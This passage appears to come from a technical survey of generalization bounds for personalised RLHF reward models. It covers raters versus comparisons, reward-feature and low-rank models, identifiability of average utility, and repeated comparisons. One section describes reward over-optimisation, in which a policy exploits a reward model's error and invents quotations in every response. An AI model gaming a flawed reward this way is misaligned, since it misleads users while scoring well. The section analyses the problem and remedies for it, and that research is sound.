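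- The random signs make the products of different raters' input vectors cancel on average, so the signed sum of m vectors has an expected length of at most √m. Multiplying by W and dividing by m gives R ≤ W/√m.
- Proposition 1 covers the remaining gap, that of the fixed model c*.

The number of comparisons per rater, n, affects only the last term of the bound, through Proposition 1. The linear step of the proof keeps only one comparison per rater, so W/√m does not depend on n. With W = 5, 10,000 raters and the usual variances, the three terms are 0.100, 0.046 and 0.007, which total 0.153. Unlimited comparisons per rater would lower the total only to 0.150. Barreto and colleagues present the result as an example of improved dependence on the variance, but this applies only to the last term, which uses the variance of the best model instead of the worst. The other two terms, which make up 95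 per cent of the total, do not contain the variance.

This argument gives 0.153 for any number of weights, while the covering argument gave 0.97 for 1,000 weights. The new figure would be about 0.075 if the proof also used the fact that dividing the loss by 4.6 makes it change more slowly.

### Can this model represent people who disagree?

A linear model on concatenated embeddings cannot represent two users who rank the same responses differently. Its output before the function σ is a sum of four separate parts,

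a(user) + b(prompt) + s(first response) + t(second response).

If a user prefers response A to response B in either order, the sum must be positive when A comes first and negative when B comes first. Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels the user and prompt terms and leaves s(A) + t(B) > s(B) + t(A). A user who prefers B requires the opposite inequality, so no set of weights can fit both users. The user's term can only shift the prediction towards whichever response comes first.

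Although the model in Proposition 4 takes the user as an input, the proposition is therefore in effect a result about rater-blind models when preferences do not depend on the order of the responses. Multiplying each of the user's numbers by each of the responses' numbers would fix this. The proof needs only a linear model and an input vector of limited length, so it would still work if the input consisted of these products. Such a model could rank the same responses in opposite orders for different users, but it would need an embedding for each new user.

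### Rater-blind or rater-aware

Let C_0 be a class of rater-blind models. Barreto and colleagues build a rater-aware class C that contains C_0. Fixing the user turns any model in C into a member of C_0. For example, a model in C can use one member of C_0 for people who like long answers and another for everyone else. Moving from C_0 to C can lower the best achievable loss, but it raises the bound on the excess loss.

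If all users have the same preferences, the best model in C is already in C_0, so the larger class only loosens the bound. If they disagree, the best model in C can be much more accurate than the best in C_0. The table continues the example of users divided between long and short answers. C_0 has 1,000 members, including one that always predicts 0.5, one that gives long answers a probability of 0.73, and one that does the same for short answers. No member is more accurate for either group than the one that favors the length that group prefers. The model learns each person's type, and everyone of the same type prefers the same length. Any member of C_0 can be chosen for each type, so the number of candidates is 1,000 raised to the number of types. There are 10,000 raters with one comparison each, the variances are the same as before, and losses are on a scale from 0 to 1.

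| Types the model can tell apart | Candidates | Best achievable loss | Limit on excess loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rater-blind) | 10^3 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 10^6 | 0.068 | 0.028 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 10^30 | 0.068 | 0.059 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 10^300 | 0.068 | 0.219 | 0.287 |

Distinguishing two types of rater is clearly worthwhile here, but a model that distinguishes 100 has a worse guarantee than one that ignores who the rater is. The sum is only an upper limit, so the actual loss with 100 types could still be lower than the rater-blind loss. Barreto and colleagues note that the bound grows with the logarithm of the covering number, so the class can become much larger with only a modest increase in the bound. But the size of the class grows exponentially with the number of people the model treats separately, so its logarithm grows in proportion to that number. If each of 10,000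 users had a separate choice from C_0, the limit would be above 9.

They also suggest that a rater-aware class could reduce the effect of the variance when n is large, because the candidate with the largest single-comparison variance in C might have a smaller V_b than the one in C_0. This cannot happen in the repaired form, because C contains every model in C_0, so the largest V_w/n + V_b in C is at least as large as in C_0. A rater-aware class can still reduce the variance for the model that training selects. In the example, the best rater-aware model has the same loss on every comparison, so both its variances are zero. Proposition 2 does not reflect this because it uses the worst candidate in the class.

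### Shared features and personal weights

A useful rater-aware class has to let people differ without treating each of them separately. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues does this by scoring a response for user h as

r_h(x, y) = w_h1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_hd·φ_d(x, y).

The d features φ depend on the prompt x and the response y and are the same for all users, while the d weights w_h vary by user. Suppose there are two features, roughly length and formality, with values (0.8, 0.2) for response A and (0.3, 0.6) for response B. A user with weights (2, 1) scores A at 1.8 and B at 1.2, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.65. For a user with weights (−2, 1), the scores are −1.4 and 0, and the probability is 0.20. In practice, training finds the features from the choices alone, so nobody has to name them.

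The implementation computes the features with Gemma 1.1 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, after replacing its final layer with one that has d outputs. Training adjusts these shared parameters and every rater's weights together. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the d weights to a few of that person's comparisons. This is logistic regression, a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. If d is too small, the model cannot express people's differences, and if d is too large, it can turn into a separate reward model for each rater.

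Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently proposed nearly the same architecture in *LoRe*. They start from a table with one row per user and one column per response, and assume that it has low rank, meaning that every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. A table of 1,000 users and 1,000 responses has a million entries, but with 5 basic rows, 10,000 numbers determine all of them. Each user's weights on the features are non-negative and add up to one, so opposite tastes require separate features. The training loss averages over each rater's comparisons before adding up the raters, so raters who made more comparisons do not count for more.

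### Fitting a new user into the theorem

Proposition 2 does not apply directly to a reward-feature model's predictions for new users, because training fits weights only for the raters in the data. Barreto and colleagues solve this by making the fitting of a user's weights part of the model. To predict a choice by user h, the model first draws s other comparisons by that user and fits w_h to them. Since the weights are no longer free parameters, a candidate is a setting of the shared features alone, and the covering number does not grow with the number of users.

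In this version, the excess loss is how much higher the loss is with the learned features than with the best features for people who supply s comparisons each. The error from fitting a person's weights to only s answers is part of L(c*), the best achievable loss, so the bound does not limit it. Barreto and colleagues suggest treating adaptation separately, as a population of one user. With s = 30 and only 1,000 candidate weight vectors, Proposition 2 would then limit the excess loss to 0.68, or 3.1 in ordinary log loss, which is far too loose to be useful.

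The solution also requires the developer to train the same way, fitting each rater's weights on some comparisons and measuring the loss on others. Barreto and colleagues describe and use training that fits features and weights to the same comparisons, so for new users the theorem does not cover the procedure they ran in their experiments.

The required procedure also changes how many comparisons each rater must make. If each of 10 scored comparisons has its own set of 30 for fitting, one rater must judge 310 pairs. Sharing one set of 30 reduces this to 40. The 10 losses then depend on the same fitted weights, so the independent unit in the proof becomes a rater together with that rater's fitting set. V_b therefore also includes the variation from the random draw of those 30 pairs.

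The best design then uses more than one scored comparison per rater. Suppose the developer has 10,000 comparisons, a million candidate settings of the features, and the same variances as before. If each rater provides 30 comparisons for fitting and one for scoring, there are 322 raters, and the limit on the excess loss is 0.19. The limit is lowest, at 0.14, with about six scored comparisons from each of 277 raters.

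Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train a model of the same form in nearly the way the theorem requires. They use 10 per cent of each rater's comparisons to adapt the weights from a shared starting point, and the other 90 per cent to improve the starting point and the features. On PRISM, the model correctly predicted 64.9 per cent of choices by new users, compared with 63.1 per cent when they trained each user's weights without this procedure. LoRe also reached 63.1 per cent, below the 64.2 per cent of a rater-blind model. However, they adapt the weights with a single step, whereas the theorem assumes the weights are fitted fully. They also give more influence to raters whose choices are hard to predict, so they do not minimise the plain training loss that Proposition 2 assumes.

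## Other theorems: shared features, and the step from reward to behaviour

For a fixed model, Barreto and colleagues' bound is tightest when every comparison comes from a different person. Several other theorems also count people and answers separately, but they give useful guarantees only if each person answers several questions, because they estimate something else. Measuring a finished model's average loss requires no knowledge of any individual, but a reward-feature model also has to learn each rater's weights. Once the developer has the features, only that rater's own answers give information about those weights.

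Counting the unknown numbers predicts most of the results below. Suppose that m raters have d personal weights each and that the shared features have q parameters. There are then md + q unknowns and mn comparisons. If there must be at least as many comparisons as unknowns, then

n ≥ d + q/m.

With d = 10 and q = 10,000, this means 1,010 comparisons per rater for 10 raters, 110 for 100 raters and 11 for 10,000 raters. Adding raters reduces the number of comparisons each one must contribute to learning the shared features, but each rater still needs to make at least d comparisons.

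### Raters as tasks

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) analyses a learner given many related tasks, such as recognising the faces of different people. The paper dates from 2000 and does not mention preferences, but its sampling scheme is the one that Barreto and colleagues use if we treat each rater as a task and each comparison as an example.

Baxter's learner chooses a set of features instead of a single model. A set of features should be judged by the loss each user would have with the best weights for that user, averaged over users. The learner can't compute this, so it fits weights to each rater's n comparisons and averages the training losses. That average is too low because the weights also fit chance patterns in each rater's answers.

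With one comparison per rater, this training loss is useless for choosing features. Suppose the model's only feature is a random number attached to each response. This feature fits each rater's choice perfectly, because the rater gets a positive weight if the chosen response has the higher number and a negative weight otherwise. Response length could not fit the choice any better. With two comparisons per rater, the random feature fits both choices for only half of the raters, and with five it fits all the choices for only 6 per cent. Length still fits every rater who consistently prefers long or short answers.

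Baxter proves that the training measure is close to the true one for every candidate set of features if both m and n are large enough. The constants are far too large for planning. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem needs at least 130,000 raters with at least 6,400 comparisons each, even when there is only one set of features to choose from. The version for neural networks is more informative about how the two numbers interact. Without constants and logarithms, it requires

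m ≥ q/ε² and n ≥ (d + q/m)/ε².

The condition on n has the form you would expect from counting unknowns. For yes-or-no features, Baxter also proves a matching lower bound on the number of examples per task, so this form is not just an artefact of the proof.

The condition on m is necessary only for new users. A developer who cares only about the raters in the data can use few raters and compensate with a larger n. For new users, the theorem requires about as many raters as the features have parameters, and more answers from the same people cannot make up for having fewer raters. Barreto and colleagues compute their features with a model of about 2 billion parameters, so the condition would require billions of raters. The condition is this strict partly because it does not account for what a language model has already learned from other text.

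The guarantee also applies to the average loss over users, so some users may still get poor predictions. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to bound how many. If the average loss is 0.1, at most a fifth of users can have a loss of 0.5 or more.

### How many comparisons each person must make

*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives exact numbers for a different model of taste. Every response is a point in a D-dimensional space, and each user prefers whichever response lies closer to their own ideal point. All users share the same measure of distance, defined by a symmetric D × D matrix. The unknowns are the D(D+1)/2 independent entries of the matrix and the D coordinates of each user's ideal point.

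Suppose first that raters could report exactly how much closer one response is than the other. After a change of variables, each answer is one linear equation, so raters must give at least D + D(D+1)/(2m) answers each on average. For D = 10, that is 65 answers from a single rater, or 11 each from 55 raters. Canal and colleagues construct sets of questions that achieve this minimum. Each rater must also individually give at least D answers, because other raters' answers can't locate that rater's ideal point.

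Real raters only report which option they prefer, and they are sometimes inconsistent. With such data, the excess loss is of order √((D² + mD)/k), so reaching a fixed excess loss takes about D + D²/m comparisons per rater. A single rater would have to make about D² comparisons, but once the number of raters is comparable to D, each has to make only about D. The guarantee covers new pairs judged by the same raters, but not judgments by other raters.

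A small test on colour preferences compared a shared measure of distance with a separate one for each person, using data from 48 people and 37 colours, with D = 3. The shared measure predicted choices slightly better when there were fewer than 20 pairs per person, and the separate measures did better when there were many. A separate model has only nine unknowns per person here, so people can soon provide enough answers to fit it, but they could not do so at the thousands of dimensions typical of language-model embeddings.

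Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, reduce the personal part from D numbers to d. They treat each user's ideal point as a weighted average of d shared prototypes. In their theorem, which assumes that the responses are random points on a sphere, the excess loss for seen raters is of order

√( d/n + (D² + dD)/(mn) ).

The paper concludes that each rater needs only about d comparisons, which the formula supports if there are enough raters. If D = 1,000 and d = 5, the requirement per rater is proportional to about 105 with 10,000 raters, mostly because of the shared distance measure, and to about 6 with a million raters. The paper gives m ≥ D² as the condition, but m well above D²/d + D is enough.

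Their result for new users is closer to the question that Barreto and colleagues ask. If the training raters and the new user all make n comparisons, the excess loss is of order

√( (D² + Dd²)/m ) + √( d/n ).

The shared part of the error now falls only with the number of raters, and the personal part falls only with the number of comparisons that each person makes. For D = 10, d = 3 and 10,000 training comparisons, the sum of the two parts is smallest with about 13 comparisons from each of 800 raters, if the omitted constants are equal. The new user must then make 13 comparisons too.

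Unlike Barreto and colleagues' bound, this guarantee also includes the error from fitting weights to only a few answers, because it compares the learned features with the best features for users whose preferences are fully known.

PAL's experiment on summaries of Reddit posts shows how much results can differ between seen raters and new users. The preferences were artificial, with a majority preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. PAL correctly predicted 92.8 per cent of choices by seen raters and, after 10 comparisons from each new user, 91.6 per cent of choices by new users. A rival method that personalises for seen raters but treats all new users alike correctly predicted 91.0 per cent for seen raters and 55.3 per cent for new users. The experiment was an easy case for PAL because the model had two prototypes and the two groups differed in only one respect.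 According to the PAL paper, the model cannot represent a new user whose tastes are not a mixture of its prototypes.

### From personal weights to personal policies

A *policy* is a rule for choosing responses, which in RLHF is the language model itself. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn a separate policy for each rater. They bound how far the policy's average true reward for that rater falls short of a target policy's, where the target can be the best policy for that rater.

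As in the reward-feature model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of d shared features. The features are functions of an embedding of length D. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The features behind people's true rewards are among the candidates.
- The raters are diverse, meaning that their weight vectors spread across all d directions.
- Two sets of features that predict nearly the same rewards for diverse raters are nearly the same, apart from a rotation.
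- There are enough comparisons for the features' variances and covariances in the data to be within about 10 per cent of their true values.

In the earlier example with features for length and formality, the diversity assumption holds if half the raters have weights (2, 1) and half have (−2, 1). If all of them have weights (2, 1), their choices reveal only the combination 2 × length + formality. The developer could not separate the two features or serve a new user with weights (−2, 1), however many comparisons these raters made.

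Without constants that depend on the range of the rewards, the square of the shortfall is at most

C² · [ d·ln(N/δ)/(mn) + (d + ln(m/δ))/n ],

plus a small term from regularisation. C measures how well the data cover the target policy's responses, and N measures the number of distinguishable candidates. The part with mn is the error in the shared features, and the part with n alone is the error in the personal weights. However, N also counts the possible weights of every rater. For linear features, ln N grows like dD + md, so the first part becomes d²D/(mn) + d²/n. Even some of the "shared" error therefore falls only with n.

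Park and colleagues also prove that no method can in general reduce the shortfall below the order of √(d/n), so at least part of the floor for fixed n is unavoidable. For linear features, their upper bound is larger than this limit by a factor of about √d. After making n comparisons, a new user gets nearly the same guarantee as the original raters.

The omitted constants are large. The theorem multiplies the shared part of the squared shortfall by about 6,400 if scores lie between −1 and 1, and by about 27 billion if they lie between −3 and 3. The multiplier grows because a wider range allows larger differences in score, and when people almost always choose the same response, their choices reveal little about how large the difference is. The theorem is therefore useful for comparing rates, but a developer cannot use it to decide how many people to hire.

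Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, drop the assumption that people's true rewards share features. They start from an existing reward model and adjust an a × b matrix of its parameters for each rater. The adjustment is the product of a shared a × d matrix and a personal d × b matrix. With m raters, the number of comparisons needed per rater grows like db + da/m, compared with ab if each rater's adjustment is unrestricted. For a = b = 1,000, d = 8 and many raters, the first expression is about 8,000 and the second is a million.

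Using shared directions adds a bias term, which measures how much of people's differences those directions miss. More comparisons do not reduce this term, and neither do more raters if the new raters differ from each other as much as the existing ones. The paper states that the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε, but the square root in its theorem implies 1/ε². In its experiment on real summarisation data, the method reached an accuracy of 74.65 per cent with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25 per cent for the best earlier method. The experiment used only the five raters with the most comparisons, so it cannot show how the error depends on the number of raters, m.

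### Why the theorems recommend different designs

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. The features in Park and colleagues' row are linear.

| Result | Target | Main assumptions | Dependence on m and n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues, fixed model | Gap between training and population loss | Raters are a random sample of users | √(V_b/m + V_w/(mn)) |
| Baxter | Loss with the best weights for each new user | Random sample of users, bounded weights | m ≥ q/ε² and n ≥ (d + q/m)/ε² |
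| Canal and colleagues | Excess loss for seen raters | Shared distance, personal ideal points | √(D/n + D²/(mn)) |
| PAL, seen raters | Excess loss | Ideal points are mixtures of d prototypes | √(d/n + (D² + dD)/(mn)) |
| PAL, new users | Excess loss after n comparisons | As above, and a random sample of users | √((D² + Dd²)/m) + √(d/n) |
| Park and colleagues | Shortfall of each personal policy | Shared features, diverse raters | √(d²/n + d²D/(mn)) |
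| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Shortfall of each personal policy | No shared features required | √(db/n + da/(mn) + bias) |

Only the row for Barreto and colleagues includes V_b/m, the error from hiring an unrepresentative group of raters. Theorems about seen raters have no such error, because those raters are the whole target population. PAL's bound for new users accounts for this error with a term in 1/√m that does not depend on how much people differ.

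Park and colleagues' guarantee for new users requires raters to be diverse rather than representative. If 90 per cent of raters like long answers but only half of users do, a single average prediction will be wrong. A model with personal weights can learn the length feature from these raters, then learn from a new user's own choices whether that person likes long answers. But the raters' preferences must differ on every feature that matters to the new user, and a developer cannot check this for features that nobody has discovered yet.

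### Bounds that count only comparisons

Many bounds on reward learning contain the total number of comparisons, k, and no number of raters. A recent example comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a linear reward with q parameters and no regularisation, their limit on the error in the parameters is

(1/ζ) · √( (q + 2√(q·ln(2/δ)) + 2·ln(2/δ))/k ),

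where ζ is the smallest slope of the function σ over the possible score differences. The formula weights errors by how much the data reveal about each parameter. For q = 84, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the square root is 0.11. The slope of σ is never above 1/4, so the limit is at least 0.45. They also treat nonlinear rewards, for which an earlier bound levelled off above zero even with unlimited data. Theirs falls to zero if the comparisons give information about every parameter.

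These results assume that all comparisons are independent and that a single true reward generates every choice. The error bound is therefore the same for 10,000 people who make one comparison each and for 10 people who make 1,000 each. It approaches zero as the same 10 people make more comparisons, even though their answers can show only what those 10 people prefer.

Even if every comparison came from a new person, so that the comparisons were independent, a single reward might not fit the population's preferences. Suppose half of all users score responses A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. A random user then prefers A to B with probability 0.69, and B to C with the same probability. A Bradley-Terry model that matches both probabilities predicts that A beats C with probability 0.83, but the true probability is 0.74. No single reward can therefore fit all three probabilities,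 even though each person follows a Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The experiment in the *Tighter Bound* paper avoids this problem because a simulated robot's own reward function, rather than human raters, labels all the pairs. The researchers trained on 100 samples and then added 50 more. Accuracy rose from 73.4 to 77.4 per cent when they added random samples, and to 96.4 per cent when they chose samples that gave information about the least certain direction in the parameters. The choice of samples can evidently matter more than a moderate increase in their number, at least when there is no disagreement about the labels.

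### When a small reward error leads to bad behaviour

The population loss measures errors on responses like those in the training data. When developers optimise a policy against the reward model, the policy produces more of the responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates, so a mistake that was rare in the data can become common. *Regret* is the amount by which the policy's average true reward falls short of the best possible.

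Suppose ordinary responses all have a true reward of 0. One in 1,000 responses from the original language model contains an invented quotation and has a true reward of −5. The reward model scores ordinary responses correctly but gives those with invented quotations +5. About 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain exactly one such response, and the log loss on these pairs is about 4.9 too high, so the population loss is only about 0.01 too high. Even with 10,000 raters who make one comparison each, the bound for a fixed model allows a gap of about 0.03 in ordinary log loss, so this error could easily go undetected. But a policy that maximises the score would invent a quotation every time, and its average true reward would be −5, compared with about 0 for the original model.

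Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). In the example, invented quotations appear in 1.2 per cent of responses for β = 2, 13 per cent for β = 1 and 96 per cent for β = 0.5. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how much the policy can improve where the reward model is right.

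Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) call this problem an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a sufficiently small reward error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to high regret, and similar problems remain with a penalty. A fixed error threshold cannot work, as the example shows. If only one response in a million contained an invented quotation, the extra loss would be about 0.00001, but a policy that maximises the score would behave just as badly.

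A calculation connects the two kinds of error. Suppose that optimisation makes no response more than w times as common as it was in the data. Any pair of responses then becomes at most w² times as common. The expected excess log loss over the true choice probabilities is never negative on any pair, so its average can grow by a factor of at most w². An average excess of 0.01 could rise to as much as 0.04 for w = 2 and 1.0 for w = 10.

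The factor C in Park and colleagues' theorem has a similar role, but it depends on the target policy instead of the learned one. If the target produces only ordinary responses, which make up 99.9 per cent of the data, C is about 1. If the target always produces a response that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, C can be as large as √1,000, or about 32. C doesn't depend on the learned policy because their algorithm is pessimistic. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward compatible with the comparisons. If few comparisons involve invented quotations, some compatible reward gives them a very low score, so the learned policy avoids them. Standard RLHF lacks this protection because it optimises against a single estimated reward.

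The *Tighter Bound* paper gives a guarantee for standard RLHF that requires data covering every direction in the parameters. Without regularisation, the regret is at most 2b/√α times the parameter error. Here b limits how fast the reward can change with the parameters, and α measures how much information the comparisons provide about the least-covered direction. In the example, a linear model with a separate parameter for invented quotations has an α of at most 0.002, so the multiplier is at least about 45 when b = 1.

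Another remedy is to correct the reward model as the policy changes. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but give more weight to responses that the current policy produces more often. This requires no new labels. In experiments on summarisation and chatbot data, the resulting policies were significantly better than those from standard RLHF.

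Reweighting makes the training loss relevant to the new policy, but it also concentrates the loss on fewer answers. Suppose the developer in the example has 10,000 comparisons and the policy invents quotations in 13 per cent of its responses. About 20 comparisons contain exactly one invented quotation, and after reweighting they account for nearly a quarter of the total weight. That part of the loss depends on the judgement of at most 20 people, even if 10,000 people took part.

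Optimisation can also magnify the error from having too few raters, and reweighting responses doesn't prevent this. Suppose 45 per cent of users always prefer long answers and 55 per cent always prefer short ones. If 10 raters are chosen at random, the chance that 6 or more prefer long answers is 26 per cent. When that happens, a rater-blind reward model gives long answers a slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises the score always writes long answers. That policy satisfies 45 per cent of users instead of 55 per cent, however many comparisons the 10 raters make. With 1,000 raters, the chance of a majority for long answers is below 0.1 per cent.

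## Proofs of what too few answers per person cannot reveal

A large enough group of raters will resemble the population, even if each rater makes only one comparison. But one comparison per rater cannot reveal some facts about the population, because two populations can produce the same data and yet require different reward models. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if populations that differ in it always produce different data. If a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind cannot determine it.

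### Two worlds that single answers cannot separate

Suppose each user has a fixed probability of choosing response A over response B, and users fall into two groups.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of users choose A with probability | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| 25% of users choose A with probability | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A wins a single comparison | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Mean log-odds of choosing A | −0.245 | +0.029 |
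| A user asked twice chooses A both times | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| A user asked twice gives two different answers | 40.5% | 37.8% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a user's choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal the difference between that user's scores for A and B. If the scores measure how much the user values each response, the mean log-odds equal the difference in average utility. B therefore has the higher average utility in world 1, but A does in world 2. Most users in world 2 mildly prefer B, but the minority prefers A strongly enough to outweigh them.

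If a million raters make one comparison each, about 475,000 choose A in either world. A rater-blind model fitted to these choices scores A 0.10 lower than B. This order is wrong in world 2, and the developer cannot detect the error.

Two answers per rater can distinguish these worlds, because raters contradict themselves less often in world 2. The difference is small, so a test based on it would need about 3,600 raters, each answering twice, to be right 95 per cent of the time in both worlds.

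All of this treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preferences. The minority in world 2 might instead care no more than anyone else but read more carefully. The results below on average utility rule this out by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in utility. Repeats cannot test that assumption, because a careful rater and a passionate one can have the same choice probabilities.

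### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited raters. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user chooses A over B with probability σ(κ·(utility of A − utility of B)). A higher κ means more decisive users. When two responses differ in utility by 1, the maximum, a user picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if κ = 1 and 99.3 per cent if κ = 5.

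If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)).

This equals 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.5 for κ = 5 and 5.0 for κ = 10.

The proof uses a population in which a small minority strongly prefers one special response. For κ = 5, suppose 19.9 per cent of users give this response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining users give it 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority chooses the special response in 99.3 per cent of comparisons and the majority in 37.8 per cent, so the special response wins half of its comparisons overall. Every other pair also splits evenly, because each user is indifferent between the two. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, against 0.080 for each of the others, but it can't be identified from one comparison per user. A method can only guess,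 and with 100 responses it will nearly always pick one with an average utility of 0.080.

Collecting more answers from each user does not help if the training method ignores who gave them. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to two or more comparisons per user for any method, including standard RLHF, that rarely picks a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. A method could avoid the bound only by using the connections between one person's answers.

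Standard RLHF is also not the best method for single comparisons. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the original language model, its distortion guarantee is the square of the number above, or 6.4 for κ = 5. With a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with κ. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, attains the lower bound exactly with or without the limit.

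### Lasting disagreement or noise?

As in the earlier 51/49 example, an even split may come from users who disagree with each other or from users who are each undecided. It may also come from users who find the responses equally good or impossible to compare and pick one at random because the form requires a choice. A developer might build a rater-aware model if users disagree, average out the noise if they are undecided, and add a "no preference" button if they are picking at random.

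Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish them. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let μ be the average answer. Let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's own average answer. This is the lasting part of the disagreement. Let α be the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it. Single forced choices determine μ and nothing else. Every combination with

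α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

is compatible with the same data. In the two worlds above μ is −0.05, so τ could be anything from 0 to 0.9975.

Asking the same person twice determines τ, since

τ/2 = (chance that two different people disagree) − (chance that one person gives two different answers).

Two different people disagree in 49.9 per cent of cases in both worlds. The differences between this figure and the table's 40.5 and 37.8 per cent give τ = 0.19 in world 1 and 0.24 in world 2. Repeats do not determine α, because the answers of someone who tosses a coin look the same as those of someone who is undecided. A developer who wants all three quantities therefore needs repeats and an explicit "neither" option, which determines α.

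The formula requires a person's two answers to be independent given that person's tastes. But raters may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement between raters. Spacing out the repeats or swapping the order of the responses might reduce this problem but not necessarily remove it.

The guaranteed sample sizes are also large. To choose correctly between the three reactions for a single pair of responses, with 95 per cent confidence and with τ and α at least 0.1 away from the developer's thresholds, the theorem requires about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 1,000 answers with the "neither" option. In simulations built to match the theory, Saravanan and colleagues needed only 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds. But most preference datasets contain each pair of responses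 only once or a few times, so a developer would have to pool many pairs to estimate these quantities.

### Why a second answer may not settle the order

Knowing how much people disagree does not show which response has the higher average utility. In the example with the special response, two answers per user would show which response is special, because users asked twice about a pair that contains it give the same answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for any other pair. But two answers cannot show whether it is the best response or the worst. Suppose the minority instead gives the special response a utility of 0 and the others 1, while the majority gives it 0.1 and the others 0. Each user's probability p of choosing the special response becomes 1 − p, so it still wins half of all comparisons, and users still give the same answer twice 62 per cent of the time. A third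 answer is needed to separate the two cases. Users choose the special response all three times with probability 23.8 per cent if it is the best and 19.3 per cent if it is the worst.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats are enough in general. They study the ranking of language models, but their setting applies equally to responses. Each rater receives one task and compares the same pair n times, choosing according to the model that Gölz and colleagues use, with a known κ. The number of raters can be as large as necessary. For a fixed κ, they prove that n must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two alternatives, and that this growth is also sufficient.

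The lower bound rests on matching moments. If a rater chooses A with probability p, a particular sequence of n answers with w choices of A has probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(n−w).

Multiplying this out gives only powers of p up to the n-th. So with n answers per rater, the data depend on the population only through the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. Worlds 1 and 2 have the same average p but different averages of p², so two answers per rater separate them. The average log-odds are not a combination of finitely many such averages, because ln(p/(1 − p)) is not a polynomial.

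The size of the difference that can stay hidden depends on how closely a polynomial can approximate the log-odds. If some polynomial of degree n stays within E of the log-odds divided by κ for every p that can occur, then the first n averages determine the difference in average utility to within E. Conversely, Aiyer and Shao take the polynomial with the smallest maximum error, E, and build two populations from the points where it reaches that error. The first n averages are the same in both populations, but the difference in average utility is at least E in one and at most −E in the other. The log-odds curve is antisymmetric around p = 0.5, so even powers of p − 0.5 do not improve the best polynomial. In the worst case, two answers per person are therefore no better than one, and four are no better than three.

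| | Largest hidden difference, 1 or 2 answers | Largest hidden difference, 3 or 4 answers |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 1 | 0.020 | 0.0007 |
| κ = 5 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Utilities run from 0 to 1, so a hidden difference of 0.21 is serious, while 0.020 may not matter. As n grows, each further pair of answers shrinks the hidden difference by a roughly constant factor, which produces the logarithm. Each pair shrinks it much less when people are decisive. A user who picks A 99 per cent of the time is hard to tell from one who picks it 99.9 per cent of the time, even though their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

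The theorem assumes no connection between a user's tastes in one task and in another. If people's rewards share features, as in the reward-feature model, answers about other prompts can partly replace exact repeats.

### An estimator that asks most raters only once

The obvious approach, estimating each rater's utility difference from that rater's n answers and then averaging the estimates, can require n proportional to 1/Δ² because the individual estimates are biased. If a rater's true difference is 1, the largest possible value, chance can push the estimate down but not up, so the average comes out too low, and adding raters does not remove this bias.

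A series for the log-odds avoids most of it:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

The term p³, for instance, is the chance that the first three answers are all A. Suppose each rater answers the same question repeatedly until the answer changes. An opening streak of L A's contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, and an opening streak of L B's contributes minus that sum. For example, the answers A, A, B contribute 1.5, and the answers B, A contribute −1. The average contribution equals the average log-odds exactly.

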